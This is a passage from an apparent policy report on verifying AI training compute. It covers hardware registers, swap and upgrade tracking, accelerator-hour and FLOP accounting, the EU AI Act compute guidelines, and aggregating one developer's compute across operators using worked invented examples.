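Most faults don't lead to a swap. Cui and colleagues counted 16,642 critical errors on Delta's GPUs over the same periods. Technicians can clear many of these with a reset or reboot, which changes the accelerator's status for a few hours but not its identity.

An unusually high swap rate may come from a bad batch or poor cooling. It may also mean that an operator is reporting healthy accelerators as broken in order to remove them. A very low rate is suspicious too, because the operator may not be recording its swaps, or the accelerators may be doing very little work. (Non-working replicas never break down.)

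But the count alone can't reveal a small diversion. If the three operators reported 66 swaps instead of 33, the total would still be within the range that Delta's figures allow, and 33 working accelerators could have left the building. The verifier therefore has to track each removed unit.

### Where removed units go

An accelerator that is too unreliable for a paying customer may still be useful to someone else. Delta's two replaced H100s are an example. When a row of memory goes bad, an H100 substitutes one of up to 512 spare rows. If no spare is available, it can often stop using the faulty region and keep running. Delta's operators replace GPUs that repeatedly fail to substitute a row, because each memory fault can end a customer's job, but the arithmetic units in those GPUs may be undamaged.

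A removed unit also keeps its label and its secret key. A store of discarded accelerators would therefore supply many genuine labels for the serial-number swapping that Avellar and Grunewald warn of. The 33 units removed in 90 days are also about twice the 16 H100-equivalents that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities under a strict treaty.

The register should therefore accept only three endings for a removed unit, each with evidence from somebody other than the operator.

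- The supplier takes it back and confirms its serial number. If it still starts, the supplier can check its key too.
- An approved firm repairs it, tests its speed and memory again, and returns it to the register as a spare.
- A recycler destroys it and lists its serial number. An inspector watches, or examines a random sample before destruction.

Units awaiting one of these go into locked storage with a deadline, so that they can't stay "awaiting repair" indefinitely. If a key signs anything after the register lists its accelerator as destroyed, the verifier knows that either the destruction record is false or somebody extracted the key.

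A licence exception in US export law already allows firms to export parts for one-for-one replacement, as the eCFR's *License Exception Servicing and replacement of parts and equipment (RPL)* sets out. The Bureau of Industry and Security's guide, *How to use License Exception RPL*, adds that the parts must be for immediate repair. The 2011 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations also required firms that re-exported such parts to ensure that the old ones were destroyed or returned, either to the United States or to the foreign firm that shipped the replacement, before the re-export or promptly after it. The exception has further conditions, and an operator would have to check whether it covers a particular accelerator and country. The one-for-one principle would suit a register in any case, because every new entry would then have to close an old one.

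### Upgrades that leave the count unchanged

An operator can also make a cluster more capable without adding any accelerators. A supplier might replace a failed H100 with an H200, for example, which has 76% more memory. A register that records only counts and total processing performance (TPP) would show no change.

Nobody in a server room can add high-bandwidth memory to an accelerator's package. Ordinary graphics cards are easier to modify because their memory chips are on the board, around the processor. A workshop with the right equipment could move the processor to a new board with more memory. The processor would still sign with its original key, so a verifier would notice the extra memory only if the device reported it or an inspector tested for it.

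Network cards can make a bigger difference. In the earlier hypothetical example, accelerators with links of 50 gigabytes per second trained 2.5 times as fast as those with links of 5. Suppose operator A, which has 2,500 servers, installs the faster cards one server at a time. A job that uses the whole cluster hardly speeds up until the last card is in, because all the accelerators wait for the slowest link. But A could run the job on the upgraded servers alone. If these are a fraction *f* of the total,

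speed compared with the old cluster = 2.5 × *f*.

The upgraded servers overtake the old cluster when *f* passes 40%, or 1,000 servers. None of the 1,000 repair tickets would look important by itself. The register needs a rule for adding them up, such as recalculating the cluster's capability whenever a tenth of its network cards have changed.

Ordinary failures would explain only a few of those tickets. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from Alibaba's data centres, where 0.057% of the links between network cards and switches fail each month. At that rate, with one link per server, operator A would have about four failures in 90 days, some of which might need only a new cable. If A replaced 1,000 cards in that time, it was upgrading them.

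Switches deserve at least as much attention. Nvidia says that the 72 GPUs in a GB200 NVL72 rack act as "a single, massive GPU" because the rack's switches carry 130 terabytes per second between the GPUs, or about 1.8 per GPU. Without those switches, the rack would have the same number of GPUs and the same total processing performance (TPP), but it would be much worse at a job that needs all 72.

Repeating the attestation regularly would reveal unreported new parts. OpenPRoT's *Attestation* describes firmware for a server's root of trust that can do this from inside the machine. The firmware requests signed evidence from the accelerators, network cards and storage controllers, and can evaluate that evidence without an outside connection. As with any lead attester, an outside verifier should ask for the signed evidence as well as the firmware's verdict.

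### Recording pooled hardware

The register lists each pooled unit once, like any other. It also needs records of who was assigned each unit, or part of it, and when. A daily inventory would miss a change that lasted only overnight, so the system that makes each assignment should log it at the time. The verifier needs these logs at least until the audit is over.

| What the operator pools | What each record binds together | When the record ends | Standards that help |
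|---|---|---|---|
| Memory on a shared link | Memory device, address range, every server that can use it | A server gains or loses access | SPDM over CXL, link encryption |
| Whole accelerators | Accelerator's key, server, customer's lease | The accelerator leaves the server | SPDM over PCIe, link encryption |
| Parts of one accelerator | Accelerator's key, size of the share, customer | The customer gives up the share | TDISP |
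| Network links | All accelerators in the group, how they connect, customer | The group or its links change | SPDM, on devices that support it |

*SPDM & Device Attestation*, a 2022 slide deck from the Linux Plumbers Conference, lists the standards that use SPDM. On the PCIe bus, SPDM supports attestation, link encryption (IDE) and a method for assigning devices securely to virtual machines (TDISP). The slides distinguish attestation, which protects against somebody replacing a device, from encryption, which protects against somebody intercepting its traffic. Neither records who used the device, so that information has to come from the pool's management software.

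**Shared memory.** Compute Express Link (CXL) lets a processor use memory in a separate box almost as if it were local. *CXL-ClusterSim* (2026) distinguishes pooling, in which each segment of memory belongs to at most one server at a time, from sharing, in which several servers use the same segment. Version 3.0 of CXL introduced sharing, but an auditor can't rely on an earlier version number to rule it out. *Aquifer* (2026) notes that some devices let several servers share a region even though version 2.0 formally allows only fixed, separate partitions.

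*TrEnv-X* (2025) mentions a commercial memory pool of up to 7.5 terabytes for up to 12 servers. If all 12 can use the whole pool and each reports it as its own, the register will count 90 terabytes instead of 7.5. Sharing also means that one customer's programs might be able to read another's data. *Space-Control* (2026) proposes isolating individual processes that share CXL memory.

The register should list pooled memory separately from an accelerator's own memory, because a pool can store far more data but is too slow to replace fast memory. *CMM-MP* (Wasef, Sun et al., 2026) presents a device that can offer hundreds of terabytes to GPUs and ordinary processors, with a throughput of up to 23 gigabytes per second. At that speed, reading a 70-gigabyte model takes about 3 seconds, compared with about 0.015 seconds for an H200 reading it from its own memory. The device also finds and assembles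 the pool itself, and applications run on it without modification. An application's logs may therefore contain no sign of the pool, and the auditor would have to get the memory assignments from the device.

**Accelerators on demand.** Some operators can move an accelerator from one server to another within a day. Each attachment should start with a new attestation, since the earlier one described a different machine. In the Linux slides, the operating system is expected to do the attesting on "bare metal" servers, which a customer rents whole. The customer usually controls that operating system, so a developer renting the server could keep its own signed evidence of every accelerator it received. An auditor could then compare it with the operator's assignment records.

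An operator can divide an H100 into as many as seven isolated parts and lease them to different customers. If it logs a full accelerator-hour for each part, one accelerator appears to supply seven accelerator-hours in an hour. Each record needs to state what fraction of the accelerator the part represents, and the fractions leased at any one time can't add up to more than one. When customers take turns on a whole accelerator instead, the scheduler's log has to show how long each turn lasted. TDISP helps a customer confirm which device its virtual machine is using, but the customer can't see the other parts.

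**Reconfigurable networks.** In some clusters, software can change which accelerators are connected to each other. An operator could lease 512 accelerators as eight groups of 64 during the day and join them into one group at night. The accelerator-hours are the same, but only the joined group is suited to one large training run. Attestation can show that a switch has the right firmware, and SPDM allows two devices to authenticate each other, but the auditor still needs the log of the software that controls the switches to learn which groups existed at a given time.

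### Accounting for every accelerator-hour

Assignment records make a simple check possible. Operator C has 5,000 accelerators, so in 90 days it has 5,000 × 24 × 90 = 10.8 million accelerator-hours. In each of those hours an accelerator was leased to a customer, idle or out of service, so

leased + idle + out of service = 10.8 million.

The developer's 2,000 accelerators account for 4.32 million hours, or 40%. These hours may be spread over all 5,000 serial numbers, because C assigns whichever machines are free. If C reassigned machines once a day, the developer's lease alone would produce 180,000 assignment records, which software can easily add up. Suppose C's records show the following invented totals.

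| Category | Accelerator-hours |
|---|---|
| Leased to the reseller for the developer | 4,320,000 |
| Leased to other customers | 5,130,000 |
| Idle | 1,170,000 |
| Out of service | 72,000 |
| Total in the records | 10,692,000 |
| Total that C's accelerators had | 10,800,000 |
| Missing | 108,000 |

The missing hours equal the full 90 days for 50 accelerators. The auditor can sort the records by serial number to look for the cause. If 50 accelerators have no records, they may have left the pool, or C may have omitted a customer. If every accelerator is missing about 22 hours, C's software is probably losing a few minutes at each handover. A total above 10.8 million hours would also need an explanation, such as C leasing the same accelerator to two customers at once.

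The auditor should also check whether the hours in each category are plausible. On Delta, servers with A100s were available 99.4% of the time and those with H100s 99.3%. At the same rates, about 65,000 to 76,000 of C's accelerator-hours would be out of service, so 72,000 is reasonable. If C claimed a million, it would need repair tickets showing the equivalent of more than 460 accelerators broken for the entire period. Out-of-service hours have to include those of healthy accelerators in a broken server. In one incident on Delta, a fault in a single GPU kept its server out of use for 23 hours, which would be 184 accelerator-hours in a server with eight accelerators.

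Idle hours are harder to judge, because an operator may need many spares. Cui and colleagues simulated a training job that needs 800 GPUs at once. The job required 160 spare GPUs if recovery from a failure took 40 minutes, and 40 spares if recovery took five minutes. At the same ratios, the developer's 2,000 accelerators would need between 100 and 400 spares. The contract should specify whether C counts these as idle or as leased, since the reseller may be paying to keep them free.

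Swaps have little effect on the total, since C would expect only five or six in 90 days at Delta's rate. The old unit's hours end when it leaves the server, the new unit's hours begin when the machine passes attestation, and the gap counts as time out of service. Spares in the storeroom are not among the 5,000 and need their own entries, because C could otherwise run them without changing the total.

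The check works only if the accelerators are alike. *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers* (Hoffman and Smith, 2026), a talk by two Nvidia engineers, contrasts the uniform capacity that large cloud companies advertise with the varied hardware underneath. If C's pool contained two versions of type X with different memory, the auditor should add up the hours for each version separately. Otherwise, the developer could pay for 4.32 million hours on the stronger version and get them on the weaker one.

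C could also balance its accounts by recording secret work as idle time. On Delta, the scheduler records when each job started and ended and which servers it used, while separate software records each GPU's activity every minute. If C keeps similar records, comparing them would show that an accelerator was busy during an hour recorded as idle, unless C had altered both sets.

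## Measuring the compute one operator supplied

Even if Operator C's records account for all of the developer's 4.32 million accelerator-hours, they may not show how much arithmetic the developer did in those hours. To convert hours into FLOP, the auditor also needs to know how many operations per second the accelerators performed.

### The estimate from the operator's side

For accelerators of one type,

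compute = *N* × *H* × *U* × *T*,

where *N* is the number of accelerators, *H* is the peak speed of each in FLOP per second, *U* is the utilisation and *T* is the number of active seconds. In the invented case, the developer rented operator A's accelerators for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. At 40% utilisation, A supplied

20,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

The table gives the same calculation for all three operators. The utilisation figures are invented too.

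| Operator | Accelerators | Peak speed of each (FLOP per second) | Utilisation | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | 1 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 40% | 6.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| B | 8,000 | 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 35% | 4.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| C | 2,000 | 1 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 40% | 0.62 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

Utilisation and active time have to cover the same period. The table uses an average over all 90 days, idle hours included, so *T* is the full 90 days. If the developer kept A's accelerators busy 80% of the time and reached 50% utilisation during that time, the average over the 90 days is again 40%. An auditor who multiplied that average by the busy time alone would subtract the idle hours twice and get 5.0 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

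Utilisation is usually the least certain of the four inputs. Operator A's figure is 4.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> at 30% utilisation and 7.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> at 50%, and both rates are ordinary for large training runs. The difference is five times what operator C supplied in total. If the accelerator count were wrong, 5,000 of A's 20,000 would have to be missing to change the figure as much as a drop in utilisation from 40% to 30%. An inspector who checked 20 at random would almost certainly find some missing.

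If the errors in the inputs are independent, the relative error of the result is roughly the square root of the sum of their squares. With an error of 1% in the headcount, 2% in the active time and 10% in the utilisation, the result is off by about 10.2%. A perfect headcount would barely improve it. (This applies to honest mistakes. Somebody who falsifies several records will make the errors point the same way.)

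### Where the inputs come from

| Input | Main record | Who could falsify it | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of accelerators | Operator's allocation log | Operator | Register, developer's job schedule |
| Peak speed | Designer's data sheet | Designer | Speed test on a sample |
| Active time | Allocation log, bills | Operator | Developer's job logs, telemetry |
| Utilisation | Telemetry, developer's training logs | Operator or developer | Power readings, the developer's own estimate of its compute |

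*Governing Through the Cloud* rates how easily a customer could distort the data that cloud companies collect. Billing data, such as the hours used, would be very hard or impossible for a customer to alter. Some companies also collect telemetry (readings that machines send automatically to the operator's monitoring software) on how busy each accelerator's processing cores and memory are. A customer could change those readings, or the ones for power use and network traffic, only by changing the workload itself, which would probably slow it down.

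These ratings assume the operator is honest. The operator stores all of these files and could edit any of them, so the ratings are of little use when the operator cooperates with its customer.

The hours on a bill are fairly reliable when the operator and developer are independent companies, because the operator wants to charge for more hours and the developer wants to pay for fewer. But Operator A's bill does not depend on utilisation, so A has no commercial reason to dispute the utilisation figure the developer reports. There is also no conflict over hours if one company is both operator and developer.

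### Comparing two records of the same thing

Suppose operator A bills 43.2 million accelerator-hours and the developer's job logs show 41.9 million, which is 3% less. Jobs do not start the moment the machines are ready, and some machines break, so a small gap in this direction is normal. If the job logs showed more hours than the bill, the auditor would have to ask where the extra hours came from. As with the register, the auditor should compare individual serial numbers and not only the totals, but here the comparison should be day by day.

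To compare utilisation records, the auditor first needs an error range for each. Suppose telemetry gives 40%, plus or minus 4 percentage points, and power readings imply 46%, plus or minus 7. The 6-point difference is within the combined uncertainty of √(4² + 7²), or about 8 points, so it is no reason for suspicion. If the power readings implied 60%, the 20-point difference would be about two and a half times the combined uncertainty, and the auditor should look for the cause. Agreement between the two figures is weak evidence if both come from the same monitoring software.

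Power readings can provide a more independent estimate of compute, since a meter on the supply line doesn't depend on what the accelerators report. The verifier would run a known job on a few servers at several levels of utilisation, measure the power at each level, and use those measurements to interpret the readings from the whole hall. The estimate is not exact because moving data also takes energy, so an accelerator that spends much of its time on memory traffic can draw a lot of power while doing little arithmetic.

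Baker and colleagues include power meters among the sensors that could show whether a data centre's declared work accounts for its total compute, which would help reveal hidden work. They list two unsolved problems. Someone still has to design suitable sensors or identify existing ones, and researchers need a way to predict the best utilisation a given workload could reach on a given cluster, along with its power draw. Without such a prediction, a verifier can't easily tell whether a reported utilisation of 30% is false or an honest result of inefficient code.

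### Why accelerator designs are hard to compare

An auditor has to know which of an accelerator's peak speeds a utilisation figure refers to. The H100's peak is 989 trillion FLOP per second for dense 16-bit arithmetic, but about 3,960 trillion with sparsity and 8-bit numbers. A job that runs at 396 trillion FLOP per second therefore has a utilisation of 40% against the lower peak and 10% against the higher one. Either percentage gives the right answer if the auditor multiplies it by its own peak, but multiplying 40% by the higher peak would overstate the compute by a factor of four.

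This matters most when the peak speed comes from one firm and the utilisation from another. If type Y's designer had quoted a sparse peak while the developer calculated its 35% utilisation from the dense peak, operator B's true compute would be 2.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> instead of 4.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

Many training runs use more than one number format. For these runs, the auditor should split the active time by format and add up the compute for each. If the auditor can't do this from the logs, using the peak throughput of the fastest format gives an upper estimate, provided the utilisation figure wasn't calculated against the peak of a slower format.

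Telemetry also differs between suppliers. The "GPU utilisation" in Nvidia's standard monitoring tool is the share of time during which at least one program was running on the chip, however few of the arithmetic units it used. Google's TPU monitoring reports a similar measure of busy time and, separately, how heavily the arithmetic units are used. Busy time can be close to 100% throughout a run that achieves 40% of peak speed. If an auditor entered 100% as operator A's utilisation, the result would be 15.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, two and a half times the correct figure.

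Even with correct peaks and comparable telemetry, two designs rarely reach the same utilisation. Type Y's peak speed is twice type X's, but at the rates in the invented case, type Y does 2.52 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP in an hour and type X does 1.44 × 10<sup>18</sup>, a ratio of only 1.75. The verifier can measure the difference by running one standard training job on a sample of each design. The job should resemble the developer's real work, and engineers should tune it for each design, because code written for one accelerator often runs badly on another.

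### Operations executed and operations needed

An accelerator usually executes more operations than the model needs. To learn from a batch of text, a model first makes predictions (the forward pass) and then works backwards to calculate how each of its parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model, should change (the backward pass). The backward pass requires intermediate results from the forward pass, called activations, which take up a lot of memory. Developers often discard the activations and recompute them when needed, which adds operations.

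A backward pass takes about twice as many operations as a forward pass. If the developer recomputes all the activations, the hardware does the equivalent of four forward passes instead of three. A run with 40% model utilisation, which counts only the needed operations, then has about 53% hardware utilisation, which counts all the executed ones. A figure labelled only "utilisation" could be either. If operator A's 40% were hardware utilisation with full recomputation, the needed operations would come to 4.7 × 10<sup>25</sup>, the same as in the earlier example at 30%.

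Several accelerators in a cluster may also carry out the same step on the same numbers, because this can be quicker than having one send the result to the others. Baker and colleagues treat this duplication as a separate problem in compute accounting.

Interruptions add to both the bill and the operation count. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B, on 16,384 H100s, stopped about every three hours. At the same rate per accelerator, a run on all of operator A's accelerators would stop roughly every two and a half hours. After each interruption, the developer has to restart from the last saved copy of the model. If it saves a copy every ten minutes, it loses five minutes of work on average, so the hardware performs about 3% of its operations twice. If restarting takes another five minutes, a further 3% of the accelerator-hours pass with no useful arithmetic.

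A failed run can waste much more. If a developer abandons a model after three weeks and starts over, the hardware has done three weeks of work that is not part of the finished model. Reserved accelerators that stand idle, by contrast, are billed but do no work. If the developer left operator A's machines unused for 9 of the 90 days, the bill would stay the same and the compute would be 10% lower.

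Which of these items to include depends on who is asking. A developer checking its bill wants the hours that A made available. An export authority with a cap on what a cloud company may supply should count everything the hardware executed, including the failures. A regulator with a rule about one model needs the compute that went into that model. An operator can't work this out alone, but its total is still useful. Heim and colleagues point out that the total is an upper bound even if nobody has classified the customer's workloads, since no single job on A's machines can have used more than the customer's total there.

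### The estimate from the developer's side

The developer can estimate its compute from the model and ignore the hardware. For a dense transformer, the standard type of language model in which every parameter helps to process every token,

compute ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. The backward pass adds about four more. The formula leaves out recomputation, so it estimates needed operations.

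Suppose the developer says it used operator A's accelerators to train a dense model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> = 6.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. At full speed, A's accelerators could have done 15.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 90 days, so the implied utilisation is about 39%, close to the 40% from telemetry. An implied rate of 90% would be implausible, and might mean that the developer did part of the training elsewhere. A rate of 10% would probably mean that A's accelerators were doing something else much of the time.

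This check is valuable because it relies on different records. But developers treat the sizes of the model and its training data as trade secrets, which operators do not normally see. A regulator would have to get these figures from the developer and keep them from A.

The formula can also be far off:

- **Sparse models.** In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active for any one token. Using the total for *P* would overstate the compute 18 times.
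- **Repeated data.** *D* has to count a token each time the model trains on it. With ten passes over the same data, the size of the data set alone gives a tenth of the true figure.
- **Long texts.** The model also compares each token with the earlier ones, and the formula ignores this. The extra work is roughly *L* ÷ (12 × *w*) of the total the formula gives, where *L* is the length of the text in tokens and *w* is the model's width, the quantity of numbers that represent one token inside it. With a width of 16,000, this adds about 4% for texts of 8,000 tokens and 67% for texts of 128,000.
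- **Training on the model's own answers.** Suppose the model writes ten answers of equal length and the developer trains it on the best one. Writing takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the ten answers cost 20 for every token that the developer keeps, and training on that token costs 6. The formula covers 6 of the 26.

The last case also affects the operator's estimate. Generating text is often limited by memory speed, so utilisation can be much lower than in ordinary training. If the developer used A's accelerators for both, the auditor should measure the utilisation of each separately.

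### The European Commission's guidelines

Some of the duties that the EU's AI Act places on providers of general-purpose AI models depend on how much compute went into training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), dated 18 July 2025, explain how to estimate it. *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown, gives two different dates in 2026 for the guidelines, but it describes the same compute criterion as the 2025 text, so the later dates are probably a mistake.

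The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. But according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will base its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

In an annex to its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) allows providers to use any method that is accurate enough and describes both formulas above, which it calls the hardware-based and architecture-based approaches. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever the number format. By this count, a cluster that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training may do up to twice as much compute per day, although its total processing performance (TPP) is the same.

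For a cluster with several types of accelerator, the annex suggests using an average peak speed, weighted by the number of units of each type. This can give the wrong total if the types also differ in utilisation. For example, a cluster might have 1,000 type X accelerators with a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second and 50% utilisation, and 1,000 type Y with a peak of 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> and 25% utilisation. Each group does 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second, so the cluster does 10<sup>18</sup>. Multiplying the average peak (1.5 × 10<sup>15</sup>) by the average utilisation (37.5%) and the 2,000 units gives 1.125 × 10<sup>18</sup>, which is 12.5% too high. An auditor can avoid the error by calculating each type separately and adding the results.

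The annex limits the 6 × *P* × *D* formula to "large" dense models, in which the number of parameters is well above a twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. This condition looks like a mistake, because a model with a billion parameters would meet it even with a text of several billion tokens, far longer than any in use. The scaling laws paper by Kaplan and colleagues, which the Commission cites for the formula, instead compares the length of the text with the model's width, as in the calculation above. A developer that trains on long texts should use that comparison.

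When the Commission assesses whether a model poses systemic risk, providers have to count all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including compute used before and after the main training run. The table compares this rule with the operator's records.

| Activity | On the operator's bill | Executed by the hardware | Counted under the guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved accelerators standing idle | Yes | No | No |
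| Recomputing activations | Yes | Yes | May be left out |
| Steps repeated after a crash | Yes | Yes | Not addressed |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data | Yes | Yes | May be left out |
| Tests of the model that don't improve it | Yes | Yes | May be left out |
| Generating private training data, including rejected samples | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generating training data that is publicly accessible | Yes | Yes | May be left out |
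| Training a separate model that scores answers | Yes | Yes | May be left out |

A provider could argue that steps lost in a crash contributed nothing to the finished model. But the guidelines also count any compute that contributes directly to parameter updates, and those steps did update the parameters before the crash erased the result. Whether to count them makes little difference when they are around 3% of a run, but it matters more for a run that failed after three weeks.

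The annex also estimates training compute for eight models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters. Six of the estimates use the model's size and training data. The other two use GPU-hours from the developer's published description. One of these two is for a language model trained for 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s. Using a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second per GPU and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the Commission estimates 6.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. At 40%, the estimate would be about 5.3 × 10<sup>23</sup>. None of the eight examples applies both methods to the same model, which would have shown how much their estimates can differ.

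Providers' estimates should be accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. If the developer reported 6.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for its work at operator A, the true figure could be anywhere from 4.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 8.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>. That range is wider than the range of estimates from assuming 30% to 50% utilisation. A developer could therefore assume 40% utilisation without measuring it and stay within the margin, as long as the real rate was between 28% and 52% and its other inputs were right.

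The margin also depends on the provider's "best judgement", so an estimate that later proves to be 50% too low is not automatically a breach. This makes it important that providers document their method, assumptions and uncertainty, as they should under the guidelines. An auditor with operator A's bills and telemetry can then test those assumptions. For example, if the developer assumed 30%, the auditor can check whether the developer's own training logs showed 45% throughout.

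## Adding up one developer's compute across operators and resellers

In the invented case, operator A supplied 6.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 90 days, operator B 4.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> and operator C 0.62 × 10<sup>25</sup>, for a total of 1.12 × 10<sup>26</sup>. California's SB 53, a law on frontier models, applies to developers who train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, as Rahman notes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). The law would apply if the developer used all this compute to train one model. Each operator supplied less than the threshold, so none could tell from its own records that the law applies.

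Whether the developer crossed the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> depends mostly on operator B's utilisation. If B reports 25% instead of 35%, its share falls to 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> and the total to 9.95 × 10<sup>25</sup>, just under the threshold. The total reaches the threshold when B's utilisation is about 25.4%. Operator C's small share changes the result only if B's utilisation was between 25.4% and 30.4%. Below that range the total stays under the threshold even with C, and above it A and B exceed the threshold without C.

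Suppose each utilisation figure has an error of 10%. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total has an error of only 6.8%. Assuming a normal distribution, the chance that the true total exceeds 10<sup>26</sup> is then about 94%. But the same developer's code ran at all three operators, so if it is less efficient than assumed at one, it probably is at the others too. In that case the total has the full 10% error and the chance falls to about 86%.

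### Comparing the total with the developer's estimate

The developer can also estimate this total from the size of its model and training data. Suppose it used all three operators to train a dense model with 600 billion parameters on 31 trillion tokens. The formula 6 × *P* × *D* gives 6 × 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 3.1 × 10<sup>13</sup> = 1.12 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the same as the operators' total.

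Two totals can agree because their errors cancel, so the verifier should also compare the shares. The developer's training logs should show how many tokens each group of machines processed. The table compares the two sets of records for the version of the case where operator B reports 25%.

| Operator | Operator's estimate (10<sup>25</sup> FLOP) | Tokens in the developer's logs | Developer's estimate (10<sup>25</sup> FLOP) | Gap |
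|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.2 | 17.2 trillion | 6.2 | 0.0 |
| B | 3.1 | 12.1 trillion | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| C | 0.6 | 1.7 trillion | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Total | 9.95 | 31.0 trillion | 11.2 | 1.2 |

The whole gap is at operator B, where 12.1 trillion tokens would have needed a utilisation of 35%. B may have calculated its 25% utilisation against a higher peak speed than the verifier used. Or the developer may have rented machines from a fourth operator and entered their tokens under B. Power readings from B's data centre would help distinguish these explanations, because a fourth operator's machines would not have drawn power there.

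If the operators' total is larger, the likely causes are different. The hardware may have recomputed activations, repeated work after crashes or trained another model as well. The verifier may also have counted some hours twice, or the developer may have declared too few tokens, possibly to stay under a threshold.

A comparison of FLOP totals can easily miss a small operator. Operator C supplied 5.6% of the total, less than the 6.8% error in the sum. Accelerator-hours are better for finding a missing contract because they don't depend on utilisation. C's 4.32 million hours are 6.7% of the 64.8 million that the three operators rented out, which is more than the roughly 3% by which bills and job logs for the same contract may differ.

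### Finding all of the developer's contracts

The verifier can add up the contracts only if it knows which ones belong to the developer. Suppose operator A's customer is the developer, B's is one of the developer's foreign subsidiaries, and C's is the reseller. The operators' files then contain three different names, and a regulator that added up compute by customer name would find three customers, each below 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

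Resellers can make a regulator's total too high or too low. If C reports 0.62 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for the reseller, and the reseller reports the same compute for the developer, a regulator that counts both reports gets a total of 1.18 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If C and the reseller each expect the other to report the compute, the total omits it. A rule would prevent both errors if it required the operator to report the compute and every firm between the operator and the developer to report only who received the capacity from it.

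Sublet capacity has the opposite effect. If the developer let a partner use 2,000 of A's accelerators for the whole period, 0.62 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of A's share belongs to the partner, although the sublet doesn't appear on A's bill. The developer could also invent such an arrangement to lower its total, so the verifier should subtract the partner's share only if the partner confirms it and adds it to its own total.

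A training run can also start at operator A and finish at operator B, in which case each may honestly report a separate run. A common run identifier would solve this. The developer would register a run with the regulator before starting it, receive a number, and give that number to every operator and reseller involved. Operators would attach it to their allocation logs, so the regulator could add up all the compute logged under that number, whoever paid for it. When the developer later fine-tunes the model (trains it further for a particular purpose), the new entry should name the original run, because the law may count both.

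The identifier is reliable only if the developer issues it honestly. A developer could register one run as two, and an operator that sees only half of the run would have no reason to object. The regulator can look for supposedly separate runs that always start, pause and resume together. It can also ask to see the finished models, since two runs should have produced two models.

### Checking who the customers are

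Operators and suppliers already run "know your customer" checks to find out who their customers are and who owns them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes a stronger version in which exporters use specialised platforms to search corporate filings for links to restricted companies. Avellar and Grunewald rate this version's effectiveness as medium. They consider it good for screening customers before a sale but unsuitable for continuous monitoring.

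They also rate three other ways of checking customers and their use of compute:

| Check | Readiness | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accredited auditors review whether exporters did their customer checks properly | Fairly established | Medium | Low |
| Exporters compare the customer's declared use with its line of business | Fairly established | Low | Low |
| Auditors examine how much compute cloud companies supplied to each customer | New | Medium | Moderate |

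None of these is rated high. The comparison with the line of business would help little in the hypothetical case, because an AI developer renting accelerators looks normal. Only the audit of what cloud companies supplied gives the verifier amounts of compute to add up.

Every operator has to identify the same corporate group in the same way before its compute can be added up. Many banks, which have a similar problem, use the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that identifies a company and links to a public record that can also name its parents. If operators recorded this code for each customer, software could match the developer with its subsidiary at B. It would not find the developer behind the reseller at C, because the two are linked by a contract, not by ownership.

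### Sharing records between competing operators

Avellar and Grunewald's audits would probably need a platform for sharing information, and the simplest version is a database that a regulator runs. Each operator would report the customer's code, the run identifier, the type of accelerator, the hours and the utilisation, and only the regulator would see the combined result.

Developers would have reason to object even to that, because the database would show how much compute each of them has and the month a big training run began. Anyone who broke into it would learn where the most valuable models are.

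The platform would harm competition more if operators could see one another's entries. Operator A would learn how much business the developer gives to Operator B and could adjust its prices accordingly. Competition authorities are wary of rivals exchanging such details because it can help those rivals coordinate.

Operators could instead calculate a total without revealing their own figures, using a standard technique from cryptography. Each operator splits its figure into random pieces that add up to it, keeps one piece and sends one to each of the others. Each then publishes only the sum of the pieces it holds. With the figures from the invented case, in units of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP:

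| | Piece held by A | Piece held by B | Piece held by C | Adds up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A's figure | 2.9 | −4.0 | 7.3 | 6.2 |
| Operator B's figure | −1.5 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| Operator C's figure | 5.2 | −6.1 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Published sums | 6.6 | −6.3 | 10.9 | 11.2 |

The published sums add up to the developer's total, but no operator has seen another's figure. (Real systems draw the pieces from a much wider range, so that a single piece reveals nothing.) However, two of the three operators could work together to find out the third's figure, and a false figure from any of them would make the total wrong. The operators must also agree on whose compute they are adding up, so each learns that the developer has other suppliers. A regulator could use the method to decide which developers to examine, but it would need the underlying records for the examination.

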